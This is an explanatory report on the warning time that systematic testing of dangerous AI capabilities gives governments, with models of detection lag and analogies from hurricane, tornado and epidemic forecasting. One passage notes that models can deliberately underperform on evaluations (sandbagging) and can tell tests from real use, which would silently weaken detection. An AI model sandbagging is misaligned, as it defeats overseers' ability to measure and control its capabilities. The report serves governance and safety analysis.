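# Lead time from systematic measurement of dangerous AI capabilities

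## What lead time means and how to calculate it

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event it warns of. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the event is usually AI systems becoming able to do something seriously dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks on their own or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Governments can get their warning from regular, standardized tests of what AI systems can do, or from anecdotes and incidents once the systems are in use and something has gone wrong. The tests will probably give more notice. How much more, and whether it is enough time to introduce the laws and controls that governments might want, depends on a few quantities that people can define and sometimes measure.

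These quantities matter because policymakers face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence risks entrenching rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The dilemma arises partly because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

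The first edition of the same assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more sharply about the danger of waiting, since mitigation might no longer be possible after a sudden leap in capabilities. It suggested that early warning systems might ease the dilemma. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, took a similar position. It argues that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rules out waiting for conclusive evidence when the potential harms are severe. It proposes preparing now for some risks and deferring others until more is known about the relevant capabilities, which is safe only if that knowledge comes early enough to leave time to prepare.

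Some analysts think the two kinds of mistake are far from equal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, on the ground that it is much worse for a government to be caught unprepared by a dangerous capability than to build test facilities too soon. This argument is persuasive for test facilities, which are cheap by the standards of national security. It is weaker for a licensing regime or a limit on computer chips, where acting on a mistaken warning could be very expensive.

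### The proposal that governments should monitor AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments measure AI systematically. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that AI kept catching governments off guard unnecessarily. Facial recognition and convincingly faked video had been researched for well over a decade before they spread through society, and anyone could have followed their progress in published papers. Governments routinely track inflation and road traffic, but for AI they called meetings of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark judged too ad hoc and too slow. Such meetings are useful, but without continuous monitoring nobody knows when to call one.

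Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is continuing to do so over time so that changes become visible. A government can learn what a system can do today from a single test score, but it needs a series of scores to calculate a rate of change and estimate how much time is left. Comparing several series is even more useful. For example, a government could move money toward defense if it saw that tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them.

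They also suggested watching the inputs to AI research, such as computing power, data and money, because these may change before test scores do. More computing power tends to yield more capable language models, so a government that knows where the largest amounts are in use has some idea of who will build the next highly capable system. Under their proposal, governments would examine products that any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to companies' internal work. This limits lead time, because monitoring of this kind cannot start until a product is on sale.

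If governments did nothing, the two predicted, companies would deploy systems that harmed other people, officials would be unpleasantly surprised and legislate in a hurry, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that suited its own commercial interests. They also saw a risk in their own plan, that a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to decision-makers, so they advised starting with small projects that answered a clear policy need.

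Much of this now exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models, the most advanced ones, since November 2023. After two years of testing, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public analysis of the resulting trends. AI safety institutes now test for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). This goes beyond what Whittlestone and Clark asked for. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting, according to Bengio and colleagues, although most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. The link between test results and decisions is harder to judge. The UK government promises in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* to use the findings to inform policy, which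 is a looser commitment than a rule that ties a given result to a given action.

Developers have partly adopted rules of that kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in the original 2024 study used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will act. Some developers also set a lower warning level, chosen to leave time to act before a model reaches the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy in which the developer runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a threshold. The developer may adjust the alert level if progress is fast enough to make the safety buffer inadequate.

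Even testing before release may now start too late. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments ensure continuous evaluation of the models that companies use internally.

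### Lead time, lead-time gain and response time

Suppose that regular tests show in January that AI systems are close to being able to shut down a hospital's network unaided. The first such attack happens in June, and investigators work out in September that an AI system carried it out. The tests gave a lead time of five months. The incident gave a lead time of minus three months, because that warning came after the attack. The lead-time gain is how much earlier systematic measurement gives a usable warning than anecdotes and incidents do. Here it is eight months, from January to September.

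One of the two numbers can be positive while the other is negative. If the tests had revealed the danger only in July, they would still have revealed it two months before the investigators did, but too late to warn anyone of the June attack.

Both numbers also depend on the event chosen, which could be the day a system first has the ability, the day the public gets access to it, or the day someone is harmed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* favors the earliest date for measures against dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. It also acknowledges that practical obstacles affect how much a new ability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. Lead times measured to different events are not comparable, even for the same capability.

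Response time is the time from the decision to act until the policy has its effect. It does not include the time needed to notice the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of how rivals could verify an agreement to restrain AI, likewise treats the delay in detection and the delay in implementation as separate quantities. Between the warning and the decision lies a further stretch in which people read the results, argue about them and seek approval. A warning is early enough when

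lead time ≥ time to decide + response time.

Five months is therefore ample for fixing a known software flaw but too short for a law that takes three years. Governments can shorten the time they need to decide by planning in advance, but the measures will still take just as long to carry out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes an "if-then" scheme in which crossing a threshold triggers measures chosen beforehand, with the people who will carry them out already assigned. The scheme doesn't require anyone to predict when the threshold will be crossed.

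A trend is legible once someone able to act could recognize it from the evidence available to them, so it can become legible to different people at different times. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years but, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, shared the results mainly inside government and with AI companies. A trend in those results could be legible to a British official long before it was legible to a member of the US Congress. Any claim about when a danger "became clear" therefore needs a named observer and the date that observer had the data.

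Some warnings are forecasts, which lose accuracy as their horizon (how far ahead they look) increases. To find out how far ahead to trust a forecaster, one can group their old forecasts by horizon, compare each with what happened, and plot the typical error at each horizon as an accuracy-versus-horizon curve. Beyond some horizon, the error is too large for the decision at hand, and the forecast is no longer a usable warning, however confident the forecaster is about the date. That limit depends on the decision. An error of a year is acceptable to a ministry deciding whether to fund more tests, but not to one choosing the month in which to restrict a model.

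### False alarms and earlier warnings that change nothing

A false alarm is a warning that no event follows. False alarms add up when tests are frequent. If a test wrongly indicates danger 5 percent of the time and evaluators run it every three months, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Acting only after two positive results in a row would bring this below 3 percent but delay the warning by one testing round. That figure assumes the errors are independent, and a badly designed test may repeat its mistake. Lowering the warning line gives more notice but also produces more alarms about systems that stay below the threshold for years.

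False alarms are hard to count because when a warning prompts action that prevents the harm, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. A fair count therefore has to check whether the capability emerged as well as whether the harm occurred.

The opposite error is to credit a warning with a benefit it did not bring. In cancer screening, doctors call this lead-time bias. Suppose a patient is diagnosed at 67, when symptoms appear, and dies at 70. Screening might have found the tumor at 64. If no treatment works, the patient would still have died at 70, but survival measured from diagnosis would have been six years instead of three.

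The same can happen with AI. In the hospital case, the tests brought the warning forward by eight months. If the only available response were a law that took three years, the attack would still come in June. The eight months matter because they change the lead time from minus three months to plus five, which allows time for responses that take less than five months in total. The value of a testing program therefore depends on which responses it newly makes feasible and what those responses would accomplish.

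### From a trend to a date

Where a measured ability grows exponentially, a short formula turns the trend into an estimate of the time remaining:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold level ÷ present level).

The doubling time is how long the measured quantity takes to double, and the logarithm gives the number of doublings left before the threshold. This calculation is often applied to the task time horizon, which the independent evaluator METR tracks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the present level is 10 hours, the threshold is 160 hours, and the doubling time is four months. The threshold is 16 times the present level, or four doublings, so it is 16 months away. With a doubling time of three months, it would be 12 months away.

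Errors can enter the formula through the doubling time or the present level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The levels were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example above, a 10 percent error in the doubling time shifts the date by 1.6 months, while a factor of 2.3 in the present level, or 1.2 doublings, shifts it by nearly five months. The shift from an error in the level is the same however far away the threshold is, but the shift from an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling. On these figures the two become equal only at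 12 doublings, a roughly four-thousandfold increase, so the present level is the larger source of uncertainty for any threshold near enough to worry about now.

A systematic error cancels in the ratio of the threshold to the present level only if it affects both equally, as it does when the threshold is a score on the same test, based on the same human timings. A threshold that refers to the world outside the test, such as the ability to do a month of an engineer's job, leaves the error in place. The present level is also becoming harder to determine. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this for abilities that bear on AI research.

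The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but AISI has found that its doubling times for hacking tasks are getting shorter. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the four doublings in the example would take just under 14 months instead of 16. Ten doublings would take about a third less time than they would at a constant rate.

### How testing can lag behind the danger

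The formula treats the present level as known, but evaluators have to measure it and can miss abilities that a system has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

They first place all dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and order the tests along it. At time t the most dangerous system has a true level y_t, which nobody observes directly. The system always fails tests above that level. Below it, a test may detect the ability or miss it, perhaps because the evaluators used a poor prompt or lacked the right tools. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y, and it rises with the number and quality of the tests in that part of the scale.

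As their estimate of the danger, Bova and colleagues take the highest level that any test has detected. In symbols, with M(y) = 1 standing for a detection at level y,

ŷ = sup{y : M(y) = 1}.

They chose the maximum rather than an average because evaluators want the earliest sign of a dangerous ability. One good demonstration proves that the system can perform at least that well.

The next step is to find how far this estimate falls short. For the estimate to come out no higher than some level y, every test between y and the true level y_t must have missed. In a thin slice of the scale of width du, the chance of a detection is r(u)du. Multiplying together the chances of a miss in all the slices gives the distribution of the estimate:

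F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to y_t.

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, this becomes exp(−k(y_t − y)). The gap between the true level and the estimate then follows an exponential distribution, and its average is about 1/k once the danger is well above zero. Bova and colleagues define bias as the expected estimate minus the true level. By this definition the bias is negative, about −1/k, so the tests understate the danger on average, although the paper calls the bias positive.

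Detection lag follows from the same distribution. Once the true level y_t has passed a capability threshold y*, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). The average lag is about 1/k on the danger scale, and dividing by the speed of progress converts it into time.

Bova and colleagues tested this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared two testing programs, one four times as sensitive as the other; their results imply values of k of about 2 and 0.5. The better program detected the crossing after half a step on average. The weaker one took a step and a half and had just under a 10 percent chance of never detecting it. They then cut both programs' sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the money for harder tests had run out. The better program missed the crossing only about 10 percent of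 the time, while the weaker one missed it 40 percent of the time. When they moved the threshold up into the poorly tested region, both programs missed it more than 80 percent of the time.

Noticing that capabilities have crossed a threshold depends on the quality of the tests just above it. Based on their simulations, Bova and colleagues still recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the threshold and tests near today's frontier. Evaluators who test only near a distant threshold see no trend on the way up and may conclude that nothing is coming. If they test only near today's frontier, their underestimates compound and they fall further behind. Bova and colleagues also simulate a competitive market in which developers invest heavily in tests at the start and then cut back. The estimates seem to improve for a while, then go badly wrong just past the threshold, when everyone has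 learned to trust them.

### What breaks the model

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that values of r(y) are hard to determine from real evaluations. Some violations of the assumptions affect lead time more than others.

The most serious problem is that the derivation assumes independence, meaning that failing the harder tests does not change the chance of passing an easier one. A system that deliberately underperforms would fail many tests for the same reason, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help. r(y) would then drop across a whole stretch of the scale without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced such underperformance, known as sandbagging, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

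Short access periods have a similar but more visible effect. Evaluators who get a model for three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They find the capabilities that are easy to detect, but k is low for the rest.

Bova and colleagues also assume no false positives, so the estimate can never be too high and never has to be lowered. Real tests raise false alarms. Worse, people under deadline pressure may dismiss a true warning as a false alarm, and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. In that case, nobody has a usable warning even though the tests detected the danger promptly.

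A single scale can also miss some of the gravest risks, which would come from combinations of capabilities. For example, a system could score moderately on both long-range planning and deception but be very dangerous because it has both. Finally, danger may not rise smoothly. A large jump between two models could carry a system past the warning line and the threshold together, leaving no lead time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* therefore objects to testing schedules that wait for someone to notice a jump in ability, since by then the jump may be larger than the available safeguards can handle.

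### A worked example in months

The following illustration builds on the model; its numbers are invented and describe no real system. Let danger grow steadily at g units a year, and put the warning line m units below the capability threshold. The tests have constant sensitivity k, and evaluators run them every D years. On average the true level is 1/k past the warning line before there is anything for the tests to find, which leaves m − 1/k units to go. The next scheduled round then comes, on average, half an interval later. So

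mean lead time ≈ (m − 1/k)/g − D/2.

If m = 0.5, k = 4 and D = 0.25 (testing every three months), then at g = 0.5 a year the first term is six months and the second, the wait for the next round of tests, is 1.5 months. That leaves 4.5 months of warning. At g = 1 the first term halves to three months but the second stays the same, so doubling the speed of progress cuts the warning by two thirds, to 1.5 months.

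| Growth g (per year) | Sensitivity k | Margin m | Testing interval | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 months | −1.5 months |

At the faster speed, even continuous testing could not raise the average lead time above three months, because the rest of the delay comes from what the tests miss. Lowering the warning line to m = 0.75 restores the full 4.5 months, but alarms then come when the threshold is further off. If hurried evaluators achieve only half the original sensitivity, the average warning arrives six weeks after the threshold is crossed.

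These are averages, and detection depends partly on chance. With the original tests, the warning comes after the threshold about 18 percent of the time at the slower speed and about 23 percent at the faster one.

The figures also don't allow for false alarms. A cautious government might wait three months for the next quarterly round to confirm a positive result before acting. At the slower speed, it would still have six weeks left before capabilities crossed the threshold. At the faster speed, they would, on average, have crossed it six weeks before the confirmation arrived.

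## Weather and epidemic forecasts: accuracy at each horizon

For decades, weather agencies have compared their forecasts with what happened, so they know how fast accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Epidemic forecasters built a shorter record of the same kind during the COVID-19 pandemic. Together they give a sense of how far ahead a measured trend can give useful warning, and how suddenly that lead time can shrink.

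### Hurricane tracks from 12 hours to five days ahead

Every six hours while a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of the storm's center at eight horizons, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure the distance between the forecast and actual positions. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the 2025 Atlantic season, and the NHC's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* gives the figures for earlier decades. The table shows mean errors in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 km). Its last column shows the errors of CLIPER5, a deliberately simple forecasting formula used as a baseline.

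| Horizon | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 | 2020–24 | 2025 | CLIPER5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 48.5 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.1 | 41.5 |
| 24 hours | 88.4 | 61.2 | 40.5 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 89.2 |
| 36 hours | 126.5 | 86.7 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 140.7 |
| 48 hours | 164.2 | 112.6 | 70.2 | 58.7 | 53.4 | 190.6 |
| 60 hours | – | – | – | 73.5 | 67.5 | 239.7 |
| 72 hours | 245.5 | 167.2 | 103.4 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 293.6 |
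| 96 hours | – | 216.2 | 144.2 | 128.7 | 110.5 | 381.4 |
| 120 hours | – | 282.7 | 189.0 | 185.4 | 162.0 | 438.5 |

In 2025 the error at five days was about five times as large as at one day. Since the 1990s, the errors at one and three days have fallen by nearly two thirds. Three-day forecasts in 2020–24 were off by 90 miles on average, about the same as one-day forecasts in the 1990s. Anyone whose decision can tolerate an error of that size now has two more days of lead time than roughly three decades ago.

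The National Hurricane Center (NHC) has used some of its improved accuracy to warn people earlier. It began publishing five-day forecasts in 2003, and in 2010 it started issuing storm watches 48 hours ahead and warnings 36 hours ahead, 12 hours earlier than before (Landsea and Cangialosi 2018, *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*). The NHC also shows the public how uncertain the forecast is at each horizon, using a cone made of circles sized to contain two thirds of the errors from the previous five years. For the 2026 Atlantic season, the circle's radius is 39 miles at one day and 200 miles at five days.

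Some forecasts miss by far more than the average. In June 2012, most runs of one major weather model predicted that Tropical Storm Debby would move east-northeast, while most runs of another predicted that it would stay almost still or move west. The official three-day forecasts for Debby were about three times as far off as the average of the previous five years. Landsea and Cangialosi doubt that better data or models will ever eliminate such cases, because small differences in a storm or its surroundings can determine which way it goes.

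### Why forecasters score themselves against a baseline

A low average error may mean only that the year's storms were easy to forecast. To allow for this, the NHC also runs CLIPER5, which knows how past storms have behaved and how the present one is moving but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. The center then calculates

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error.

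Skill at 48 hours in 2025 was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) ÷ 190.6, or 72 percent. At 12 hours it was 52 percent, although the forecast error was much smaller, because a storm's current motion predicts its position half a day later fairly well. At five days it was 63 percent. A forecast can therefore be most accurate at short horizons but add the most information at somewhat longer ones.

The baseline matters most in an unusual year. The NHC's five-day forecasts of storm intensity in 2025 were off by 20.4 knots on average, 50 percent more than in the previous five years. But the storms were also harder to forecast, and the error of the simple intensity formula used as the baseline rose by 90 percent. Measured against that baseline, the NHC's skill at five days rose from 32 to 46 percent.

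The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tracked the skill of its forecasts since 1981. One of its main scores measures, for each month, how many days ahead the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal air-pressure patterns stays above 80 percent. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found this score consistently high but with no clear recent improvement, partly because variation within and between years masks small gains.

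Other ECMWF measures have improved more clearly. After one upgrade, its temperature forecasts for about 1.5 km above the ground over Europe stayed above a set level of skill for more than ten days for the first time. The error of its six-day pressure forecasts reached a record low in both hemispheres in the latest year that Haiden and colleagues assessed. They compared this with the error of persistence, a forecast that assumes the weather stays as it is. Persistence had also become slightly more accurate in the Southern Hemisphere, so steadier weather probably contributed to the record there. In the Northern Hemisphere it had become less accurate, so the record there came from better forecasting.

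ECMWF also compares its current forecasts with those of ERA5, an older version of its system that stays fixed while the operational one changes. Both forecast the same weather, so a widening gap must come from the newer system. By this test, 2025 brought the largest improvement in more than a decade. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* attributes it to upgrades made at the end of 2024. Those upgrades helped most at short horizons. Haiden and colleagues report that northern winter temperature forecasts improved by 11 percent at one day but only 2 percent at ten days.

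### How much of the progress came from keeping score

Measurement itself probably helped make weather forecasts better, but most of the improvement also required other things. Landsea and Cangialosi credit more realistic global weather models, far more satellite data, better ways of feeding those data into the models, and the regular blending of several models' forecasts. Finer-grained models also need more computing power, and one of ECMWF's upgrades halved the grid spacing for its multiple forecasts from 18 km to 9 km.

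The timing of the improvement supports the same conclusion. A longer version of the National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* begins in 1970. Its figures for the 1970s imply an average 24-hour error of about 116 miles, compared with 88 in the 1990s and 41 in the 2010s. The error fell by about a quarter over the first two decades and by more than half over the next two. The early figures exclude tropical depressions, which are harder to forecast, so the early improvement was probably somewhat greater. Still, the center had records of its errors throughout, and Landsea and Cangialosi place the "huge improvements from global models" after the 1990s.

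Scores contribute directly to accuracy when forecasters use them to weight models. HCCA, an NHC blend, weights its component models by past performance and corrects their usual biases. In 2025 its track errors were 11 to 15 percent lower than those of TVCA, which takes a plain average. The two blends may contain different models, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference, and over 2023–25 TVCA was slightly better at the longer horizons. Even if the weighting did explain the whole difference in 2025, its effect would be small compared with the reduction in track errors of nearly two thirds since the 1990s.

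Scores also contribute indirectly, by helping forecasting centers tell whether a change to a model improved it. This contribution is harder to measure and could be larger. ECMWF tested its 2024 upgrade on many variables at many horizons, found better results in 73 percent of the comparisons for its main set of forecasts, and tuned the final version to balance gains against losses. Hurricane forecasters could use scores to compare models in 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in real time. On the same set of Atlantic forecasts, Google DeepMind's model missed by 67 miles at three days, the official forecast by 81, and the US government's main global model by 129. Without a common record, forecasters might have argued for years about which of these to trust.

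### When extra minutes of tornado warning do not save lives

Hurricane forecasts give people days to leave, whereas tornado warnings give them minutes. Simmons and Sutter (2008), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether more minutes of warning meant fewer casualties. They used records of tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002 to compare deaths and injuries by whether there was a warning and how far in advance it came.

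Tornado warnings consistently reduced injuries, by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times did not reduce them further. Rumer Chatwin's 2024 student paper, which revisits the subject, says the earlier model showed that tornadoes with more than 30 minutes of warning were as deadly as those with none.

Simmons and Sutter had no information on how the victims died, so they could not tell whether the extra minutes did harm or merely failed to help. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons suggested that a long warning might tempt people to drive away, although a car is much more dangerous in a tornado than a house. He noted that eight of the 23 people killed in recent tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri had been in cars, but he did not know whether they were fleeing. The largest tornadoes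 may also be the easiest to spot early, which would make long warnings look less useful than they are.

The evidence that warnings themselves are valuable is stronger. After the United States installed Doppler weather radar, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35 to 60 percent, and expected deaths were 45 percent lower. Additional minutes seem to stop helping once people have had time to reach shelter. Longer lead times would help only if people could use them for something that takes longer than sheltering and protects them better.

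False alarms also do measurable harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent, other things being equal. These effects are about as large as those of lead time. A weather service that issued more warnings to miss fewer tornadoes might therefore save no one, because people would take each warning less seriously. A government that sets its warning threshold for AI very low could face the same problem.

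### COVID-19 forecasts from one to four weeks ahead

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week dozens of teams submitted forecasts in a common format, and the organizers combined them into an ensemble forecast. Every team had to give ranges as well as a central estimate, so evaluators could check how close the forecasts came and whether the ranges were too narrow or too wide.

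Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. They measured error with the weighted interval score, which rises when a forecast's ranges are wide and when the outcome falls outside them. On average, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at that horizon as at one week.

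Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within a forecast's stated range, so a 95 percent interval should have 95 percent coverage. The Hub's ensemble achieved 90 percent for deaths, and coverage for most models changed little between one and four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that coverage fell more for the ensemble in the CDC's influenza program.

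| Horizon | COVID-19 deaths: best model's score | COVID-19 deaths: baseline's score | Influenza coverage, 2021–22 | Influenza coverage, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 24.9 | 35.8 | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| 4 weeks | 39.9 | 70.1 | 83.7% | 77.9% |

Epidemic forecast error grows less steeply than hurricane forecast error, but epidemic forecasts improve less on their baseline at short horizons. One week ahead, the best model of deaths beat the baseline by only 30 percent, whereas the NHC's track forecasts beat theirs by 64 percent at one day. As with hurricanes, the advantage over the baseline grew at a longer horizon, to 43 percent at four weeks.

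Forecasts of cases were much less reliable than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. For states and territories, only seven teams' models beat a baseline that assumed no change. No team's 50 percent prediction intervals captured more than 36 percent of outcomes at any geographic scale, and both errors and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also found that several models of deaths beat a baseline up to four weeks ahead, while models of cases did so only at shorter horizons.

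Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they come later, which also made forecasts of deaths less useful for an early response. When reported cases rise, deaths are likely to rise a few weeks later, but nothing in the usual health data gives comparable notice of a rise in cases.

Forecasting methods have improved since then. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that wrote and refined its own forecasting models. In tests on US COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, these models had an average error score of 26, about 10 percent lower than the official ensemble's 29. However, the earlier forecasts had failed during sudden changes such as the arrival of the Omicron variant, and the 2024–25 season had no comparable change.

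### Failure when the trend turned

In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the Hub ensemble's 95 percent intervals for cases in the states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes, even one week ahead. Coverage again fell below half as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. In the last set of case forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95 percent interval for most locations at every horizon.

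Forecasters underestimated cases when they were rising and overestimated them when they were falling, as Cramer and colleagues also found for deaths. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when the increase was about to end. The models mostly extended the recent trend. A forecast of no change beat many of them even when cases were rising or falling fast, because its uncertainty ranges were wider.

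Large changes were also hard to forecast elsewhere. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that models were fairly accurate in early 2021 while restrictions were stable, but less accurate in forecasting the rebound that the Alpha variant caused in March.

The Hub's average accuracy overstates how much warning people had when they most needed it, but judging forecasters only on turning points would not be a fair remedy. Cramer and colleagues point out that it could favor a model that regularly predicts dramatic changes, most of which never happen. Such a model would give early warning of every wave, along with many false alarms.

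### How far ahead wastewater ran

Measuring the virus in sewage could in principle provide the missing early signal for cases, since infected people may shed virus before they seek a test. In *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (2020), Peccia and colleagues sampled sewage sludge in the New Haven area of Connecticut during the first wave. The concentration of viral RNA led positive tests by six to eight days when they dated the tests by official report, but by only zero to two days when they dated them by sample collection. It led hospital admissions by one to four days.

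Most of wastewater's apparent lead over cases therefore came from slow reporting of tests. Officials who see only the reports still gain that time, but faster reporting would have given them much of it without wastewater sampling. The gain also depends on how quickly the laboratory processes the sludge. If a wastewater result takes three days to reach the health department, it no longer provides earlier warning than tests that arrive the same day.

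Later attempts to use the wastewater signal do not suggest a large, dependable gain. Lopez and colleagues describe mixed results from combining wastewater and clinical data to estimate case counts. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys made case forecasts modestly more accurate. Wastewater therefore probably gives an advantage of days, which varies with how well a place already tests its population. Wastewater sampling may be more valuable where few people get tested, because the alternative there is to wait until patients reach the hospital.

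### Physics, behavior and new variants

A hurricane is steered mostly by larger air currents, which follow physical laws that do not change between seasons. Forecast errors come mainly from imperfect initial measurements and models, and they grow at a fairly regular rate. Landsea and Cangialosi cite a 1998 estimate that track errors double every 45 hours and a 2011 estimate, based on much better models, that they double about every 40 hours.

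A doubling time of this kind limits accuracy. Landsea and Cangialosi applied the 40-hour figure to the errors of 2012–16 and suggested that forecasters might reach the limit within about five seasons. The average error at 12 hours in those years was 25 miles, which gives a limit of about 31 miles at one day, 71 at three days and 164 at five. The 2024 errors were lower at all three horizons, at 28, 67 and 115 miles, and 2024 set records at every horizon (Cangialosi and Martinez 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*). In 2025 the errors rose to 33, 85 and 162 miles. Easy storms may partly explain one good season, and a smaller error at 12 hours lowers the limit at every later horizon. The estimated limits were too pessimistic, but small errors still grow until they make the forecast useless.

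Some weather forecasts are unreliable even though they are based on physics. A storm's winds sometimes strengthen by 30 knots or more in a day, which the National Hurricane Center still finds very difficult to predict. In 2025 the center underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would intensify before it struck southern Mexico.

Epidemics are also hard to forecast because the way they spread changes. People stay at home when they see friends fall ill or hear a worrying forecast, and governments close schools and later reopen them. If a forecast prompts enough people to be careful, it may prove wrong as a result. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behavior would change during the forecast period. A new variant can also change how fast the virus spreads, and forecasters cannot learn this from data on older variants.

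Forecast errors grow quickly after such a change. Suppose forecasters expect cases to stay level, but a new variant makes them grow by half every week. The forecast will be a third too low after one week and 80 percent too low after four. Measuring current cases more accurately would barely help, because the error is in the assumed growth rate. Trends in AI capabilities also depend on what people decide to do, so they may change suddenly too.

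This difference makes past errors a more reliable guide for weather forecasts than for epidemic forecasts. The NHC can base next season's cone on the errors of the last five years because the atmosphere will behave much as it did before. When Omicron reached the United States, the Forecast Hub had more than a year of scored case forecasts, but case counts still fell outside its 95 percent intervals in most places, even one week ahead.

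## Technology costs: what a long record adds to a trend forecast

Technology costs depend on people's decisions, as epidemics do, but they have followed much steadier trends. Many have fallen by a similar percentage each year for decades. The best-known trend is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time. They have also measured how well such trends would have predicted later costs. These results can be used to calculate how much a longer record improves a forecast and how much error would remain however long the record was.

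### A test on 53 technologies

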